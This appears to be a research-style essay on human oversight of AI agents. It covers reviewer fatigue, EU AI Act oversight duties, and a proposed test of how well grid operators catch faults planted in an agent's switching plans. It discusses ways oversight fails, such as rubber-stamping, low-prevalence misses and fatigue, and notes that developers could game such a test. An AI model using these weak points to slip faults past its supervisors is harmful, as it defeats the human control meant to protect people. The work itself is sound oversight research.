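Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, several of whom work at the Boston Consulting Group, surveyed 1,488 American workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (*Harvard Business Review*, March 2026). They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. The trade publication ITPro puts the share at 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% in management.

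Oversight was one of the main factors associated with the fatigue. According to Hallsworth, people whose work with AI involved a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. But BCG notes in its summary that replacing repetitive tasks with AI could relieve emotional exhaustion. This fits the distinction between attentional load and checking fairly well, because people can stop attending to a task they hand over completely, but not to one they must still answer for.

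The survey cannot show that oversight causes fatigue, because tired people may find oversight harder, and employers may give the most oversight to people who already have the most work. Its definition of fatigue also includes the cause, so respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI had tired them. Nor does fatigue measure the quality of oversight, since someone who feels fresh may have approved everything.

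### Can an agent ask for approval too often?

If supervisors tire, sending them more decisions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this in a simulation with 125 actions of the kind coding agents take. An automatic guard let some actions through and passed the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 10, 25 or 50 reviews, after which its reliability fell by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

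| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Risky actions that get through at that share | Risky actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, the simulated reviewer stopped more risky actions by seeing fewer of them. Turan states that this follows from the assumptions and is not a finding about people. For instance, the reviewer never takes a break, and two-thirds of the actions in the set were risky, whereas most of a real agent's actions would be routine.

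Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the decline is real but that the assumed starting point of 100% is much too high, since the testers caught 17% of dangerous commands at the beginning. When fresh reviewers miss that many, giving them something they can judge matters more than fine-tuning the number of requests.

Turan also found that language models playing the role of reviewers disagreed about which actions were risky. A "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, while a "cautious" one considered only 45 safe. Human supervisors would presumably disagree too. This is a problem for signal detection theory, because sensitivity has a clear meaning only when someone can say which actions were harmful.

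### What European law asks of supervisors

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the supply of electricity, so the grid operator's agent could well be covered, but an ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't be. The purpose of oversight under Article 14, which Langer, Lazar and Baum quote, is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

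As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into products that already had their own safety rules. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 put the dates back to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 sets no measure of attention, such as a limit on load, a minimum time per decision or a required catch rate. Hallsworth complains that the Act ignores whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. This is fair about attention but not about skills, because Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise such rules in general for specifying what overseers must be able to do but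 barely addressing whether they realistically can. The duty concerning automation bias is an example. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent the bias, so a supervisor could be fully aware of it and still approve the wrong plan.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, uses a stricter definition, under which human oversight is effective when a person's involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The supervisor who catches nine of the ten harmful actions meets this definition even if the work is easy, while the one who approves all 1,000 actions does not, however long they look at the screen. But to apply the definition, an employer has to know that there were ten harmful actions, and in ordinary work nobody has counted them.

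## How could an AI agent's attentional demand be tested?

Seeded faults are mistakes that a tester plants in an agent's work, so the tester knows how many there are to catch. A test for the grid operator could combine them with the DRT and a reference task. The proposed design below uses established methods but is not an existing standard, and its numbers are only illustrations.

The EU AI Act requires competent overseers, but Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that it does not specify how people keep their competence once AI does the routine work, or how an organisation verifies that they can manage when an automated check is unavailable. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers proficiency, training and ongoing evaluation. Gan and Gan want to tie these activities to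 a stated target, such as catching 90% of a particular kind of error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), from a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, attributes effective oversight to how detectable the errors are, how well overseers can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. A test of an agent should cover all three.

### Who takes part

NHTSA tests devices on ordinary drivers, but a test of an agent that runs a power grid, for example, would need qualified operators who are new to the agent and are given practice with it before the test. NHTSA also excludes anyone with a direct interest in the result. An operator who helped to develop the agent should therefore not take part, and one who expects to lose a job to it may not be impartial either. In a small profession, it may be hard to find operators without such an interest.

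The mix of participants can decide whether a task passes. Ranney, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Driver Behavior During Visual-Manual Secondary Task Performance*, had 72 people dial phone numbers and tune a radio in a simulator. Dialling a ten-digit number failed the 12-second criterion in all three groups of 24, but it passed when the researchers left out everyone over 59. A tester should therefore set the mix of ages and experience before seeing any results.

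### What could replace the radio

The control room's existing alarm panel is the closest match to a car radio, because every operator knows it and uses it alongside other work. But acknowledging an alarm takes much less judgment than assessing a switching plan, so almost any agent that explained itself would look too demanding by comparison. Familiar equipment may also demand too much attention already. Computer security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot deal with 67% of them, according to figures cited by Conklin and colleagues. A limit based on an alarm panel that overloaded its operators this much would be far too lenient.

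Checking a switching plan written by a human colleague is a better reference task. It requires the same facts and kind of judgment as checking an agent's plan, and the tester can plant the same faults in both sets of plans. The tester can then compare how many faults operators catch as well as how hard they work.

Some colleagues write clearer plans than others, so the tester should use plans from several of them. The radio-tuning tasks behind NHTSA's limit had a similar problem, as their total eyes-off-road time varied almost twofold. The tester should also remove the colleagues' names, because operators learn whose work needs a second look. An agent that passed would be no harder to supervise than a colleague, but operators may not check each other's work well enough, so the employer should also set a minimum catch rate.

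### What the operators would do

The test would run on a training simulator, where a bad plan can do its damage harmlessly. Each operator would watch the network display and deal with voltage problems under five conditions, in varying order:

- with no other task
- with an easy memory task
- with a hard memory task
- while checking colleagues' plans
- while supervising the agent

The memory tasks give the DRT results a scale. The easy task could be the 1-back and the hard task the 2-back, as in NHTSA's study of voice controls. Suppose operators respond in 400 milliseconds with no other task, 450 with the 1-back, 560 with the 2-back and 510 with the agent. The agent adds 110 milliseconds, or 69% of the 160 that the 2-back adds. A laboratory with a stronger vibrator would record different times but might well get a similar percentage. The scale does not show how much load is too much for a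 supervisor.

The memory tasks need only short runs, since Ranney and colleagues found in their DRT study that two minutes worked best. Sessions with the agent have to be much longer, or they would end before vigilance falls. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of airport X-ray screeners whose detection rate began to drop after ten minutes under high workload, then dropped faster as the shift went on. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. Sessions of 90 minutes would be long enough for a decline to appear, but they could not reproduce three quiet weeks with a reliable agent.

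The tactile DRT would run in only half of the long sessions, because the signals might keep a bored operator alert or distract a busy one. The tester could then compare how many faults operators catch with and without it.

### What airports have learned from false threats

Airports have planted faults for decades, using threat image projection (TIP). Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 about people monitoring radar and inspecting industrial products. TIP adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether TIP added it. If so, they check the bag again without the added image, in case there is also a real threat.

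In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these false threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the false threats were also more likely to find the real items. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the false threats. Planted faults can therefore show which supervisors are better, or whether they are improving, but can overstate how many real faults they catch.

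Rating an individual reliably takes many planted faults. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, which took an average of 214 planted faults. An operator who met two planted faults in each 90-minute session would need 50 sessions just to reach 100. In a test of reasonable length, researchers can therefore judge the agent by pooling the operators' results, but they cannot reliably rate each operator.

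Suppose twelve operators each complete four long sessions with the agent. It proposes a plan every three minutes, and two of the 30 plans in each session are faulty, making 96 faulty plans and 1,344 sound ones in total. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 400 sound cases would give an estimate of sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, with a standard error of 0.16. Consider two agents tested at that precision, with operators wrongly blocking 5% of each agent's sound plans. If operators caught 50% of the faulty plans with one agent, they would have to catch about 67% with the other for the difference to be clear. The larger number of sound plans in this design would improve precision somewhat, but repeated decisions by the same twelve people are not independent, which would reduce it.

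The check for interference from the DRT would be even cruder. With 48 faults in each half of the sessions, the catch rate would have to change by about 20 percentage points for the change to be distinguishable from chance.

### How planted faults change behaviour

The test's rate of one faulty plan in 15 is far higher than a good agent's would be. If the real rate is one in 1,000, operators see faults 67 times as often in the test as in ordinary work, and people are better at finding things that turn up often. If the careful supervisor in the signal detection example, with a sensitivity of 2.9, tried to be right as often as possible, the model predicts a catch rate of 71% when one plan in 15 is faulty but only 18% when one in 1,000 is. Visual search experiments found a smaller effect than the model would predict.

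TIP is partly meant to exploit this effect by making threats less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested the idea on students who searched for two rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, the researchers planted extra targets, 80% of them one letter and 20% the other. The students' catch rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the more often planted letter. It rose from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, which could have been chance. Telling students after each planted target whether they had missed it seemed to help with the less often planted letter too.

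If the same is true of supervisors, planting overloaded lines in an agent's plans would make the operator better at noticing overloaded lines, but perhaps no better at noticing a repair crew in danger. The employer also could not expect the same catch rate after the test unless the planting continued in daily work. Software would then have to block every plan with a planted fault that the operator approved before it reached a real switch, and planting should stop during a storm.

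Planted faults can also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 images from TIP. About one false threat in six looked artificial, for instance because it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The badly aligned ones were easier to spot but too few to distort the results much. The researchers estimate that without them, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the false threats instead of 11.7%.

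A crude fault planted in a switching plan could be much easier to spot than a real mistake. If the tester just changes a line number, the plan no longer matches the agent's explanation of it, whereas an agent that has made a real mistake may explain it persuasively. The best faults to plant are therefore the agent's own mistakes from earlier trials, along with its original explanations of them. Gan and Gan also recommend that independent experts decide in advance which cases are faulty. They warn that even then, the test measures only how well people detect the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

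Penalties can change behaviour for the worse. When a security company at an Italian airport began docking pay for low TIP scores, guards started pressing the button for nearly every bag, and they kept doing so after the penalties ended. This raises TIP scores because they usually count only the share of false threats found. A test of supervisors must therefore also count the sound plans they block.

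### Timing the rescue

The operator has to stop a fault as well as notice it, so the tester would record when the fault first became visible, when the operator paused the agent and when the network was safe again. Some faults should appear partway through a sound plan, because people seem to pay less attention once an agent has started work.

The share of faults that operators stop before they become irreversible is a better result to report than the average time taken to stop them. The average would be misleading for the same reason as the DRT's mean response time, since it leaves out the faults that nobody noticed. Suppose operators notice 60 of the 96 faults and take 25 seconds on average to stop them, but 12 of those 60 have already become irreversible by then. The operators have stopped only 48 faults in time, or half. The individual times are still useful for working out how long the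 agent can safely go unattended.

### Reading button presses and caught faults together

Each agent's results can be compared with the same operators' results from checking their colleagues' plans. Their DRT responses then count as "fast" if they were at least as quick with the agent as with colleagues. The operators caught "many" faults if they caught at least as large a share with the agent, without blocking more of the sound plans.

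| DRT responses | Faults caught | What this may mean | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Many | The agent is easy to check, or the planted faults are too obvious | Plant subtler faults |
| Fast | Few | Operators approve plans without checking them, or cannot see what they need to check | Show them the missed plans again, with plenty of time and a warning that some are faulty |
| Slow | Many | Checking is hard work but succeeds, perhaps at the expense of the network | Count missed voltage problems, and see whether operators catch fewer faults late in the session |
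| Slow | Few | Operators are overloaded, bored or worn out | Slow the agent down, add a small task or give them a rest, one at a time |

The agent with fast responses and few caught faults would pass a driver-distraction test, although it is probably the most dangerous of the four. If operators find the faults on a second look, the information was available and they had not used it. If they still miss them, the problem is the display or their training. An expert with access to all the network data could help show which by checking whether the display contains enough information to reveal the faults.

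The agent whose operators respond slowly and catch many faults would do badly in a driver-distraction test, but it may suit a control room well. The employer would need to know whether the extra effort leaves operators enough attention for the network, and whether they can sustain that effort for a whole shift.

Operators who respond slowly and catch few faults may be overloaded, bored or tired. Slowing the agent down should help if they are overloaded, a small extra task should help if they are bored, and a rest should help if they are tired. The tester has to try these remedies separately, because an improvement after all three would not show which problem the operators had.

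### How much can 24 people show?

NHTSA passes a task on each criterion if at least 21 of 24 people meet the limit. This may look like proof that 85% of all drivers would meet it, but the result depends heavily on who happens to be in the sample. If p is the share of all users who would meet the limit, then

chance of passing = sum of C(24, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(24 − k), for k = 21, 22, 23 and 24

where k is the number of people in the sample who meet the limit, and C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 24. When p is 0.85, the four terms are 22.5%, 17.4%, 8.6% and 2.0%, which add up to about 50%. A task that exactly achieves the 85% goal therefore passes half the time.

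The next table gives the chance of passing under this rule, under a stricter rule with 48 people, and under a rule for a small group of experts.

| Share of all users who would meet the limit | At least 21 of 24 | At least 46 of 48 | At least 7 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4% | Under 0.1% | 26% |
| 85% | 50% | 2% | 66% |
| 95% | 97% | 57% | 94% |

The 21-of-24 rule is good at separating clearly bad tasks from clearly good ones but unreliable for tasks in between. When Ranney and colleagues tested three groups of 24 people, ten-digit dialling passed the criterion for long glances in two groups, where 23 and 22 people met it, and failed in the third, where 19 did. They calculated that when exactly 21 of 24 people meet a limit, the true share of people who would meet it could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%. To be confident that the share is at least 85%, they would need 46 of 48 people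 to meet the limit. Under that rule, however, a task would fail 43% of the time even if 95% of people could meet the limit.

A control room may not have 48 operators, or even 24. With eight, the nearest equivalent is to require seven of them to pass. An agent that only 70% of operators could supervise properly would then pass about a quarter of the time. Requiring all eight to pass would cut that chance to 6%, but it would also reject a third of the agents that 95% of operators could supervise properly.

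An employer that tests every operator who will use the agent does not need to generalise to anyone else. It still has to find out whether the same people would do as well on another day, so repeated sessions would be more useful than extra recruits. It should also look at how many faults each person stopped instead of counting passes, since a pass-or-fail result does not distinguish someone who narrowly failed from someone who failed badly. An 85% pass rate is also a poor target for a control room, because 21 of 24 operators could pass and the agent would still lack proper supervision whenever one of the other three worked the night shift alone.

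### How long would a result stay valid?

Once a test matters, developers will design for it. Besides stripping the screen to improve the DRT score, they could raise the catch rate by making the display highlight exactly the kinds of fault in the test. Keeping the faults secret and replacing them regularly would make this harder, but may not be enough. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, at least 10% of the false threats were new each year, yet the average detection rate climbed above 90%. Screeners may have become more skilled or simply recognised the images. As their scores bunched together near the top, the number of false threats needed per screener for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189.

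Practice with the agent also changes the result, so operators should repeat the test after several weeks of use. If their DRT responses are faster by then, the planted faults would help show whether they are checking less.

Operators may also lose the ability to manage without the agent. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, in which doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of unaided procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain part of the drop. US nuclear regulators already guard against lost skill by requiring reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status, and to take an operating test every year. Grid operators could similarly check some plans without the agent's help and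 take a regular test on the simulator.

Model updates are the hardest problem. A car's radio may stay the same for years, but an agent's developer can replace its model at any time. The new version may act faster, give different explanations and make mistakes that the old one never made. A test result therefore applies only to one version of the agent, with one display and one set of permissions. Repeating the sessions with the agent alone would take 72 hours of operators' time (twelve people, four sessions each, 90 minutes a session), which is too much to do for every update.

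Planting faults in daily work would be a cheaper check. If each of the twelve operators met two a week, the employer would have 96 results after four weeks, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. The employer would easily notice a fall to 60% but might miss a fall to 75%. The planted faults also wouldn't cover everything a new version might do. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to an agent designed to be flexible, and that thorough testing of agents costs more than most organisations can afford. If the developer released a new model every month and the employer couldn't refuse the update, the employer would finish measuring each version just as the next one replaced it.
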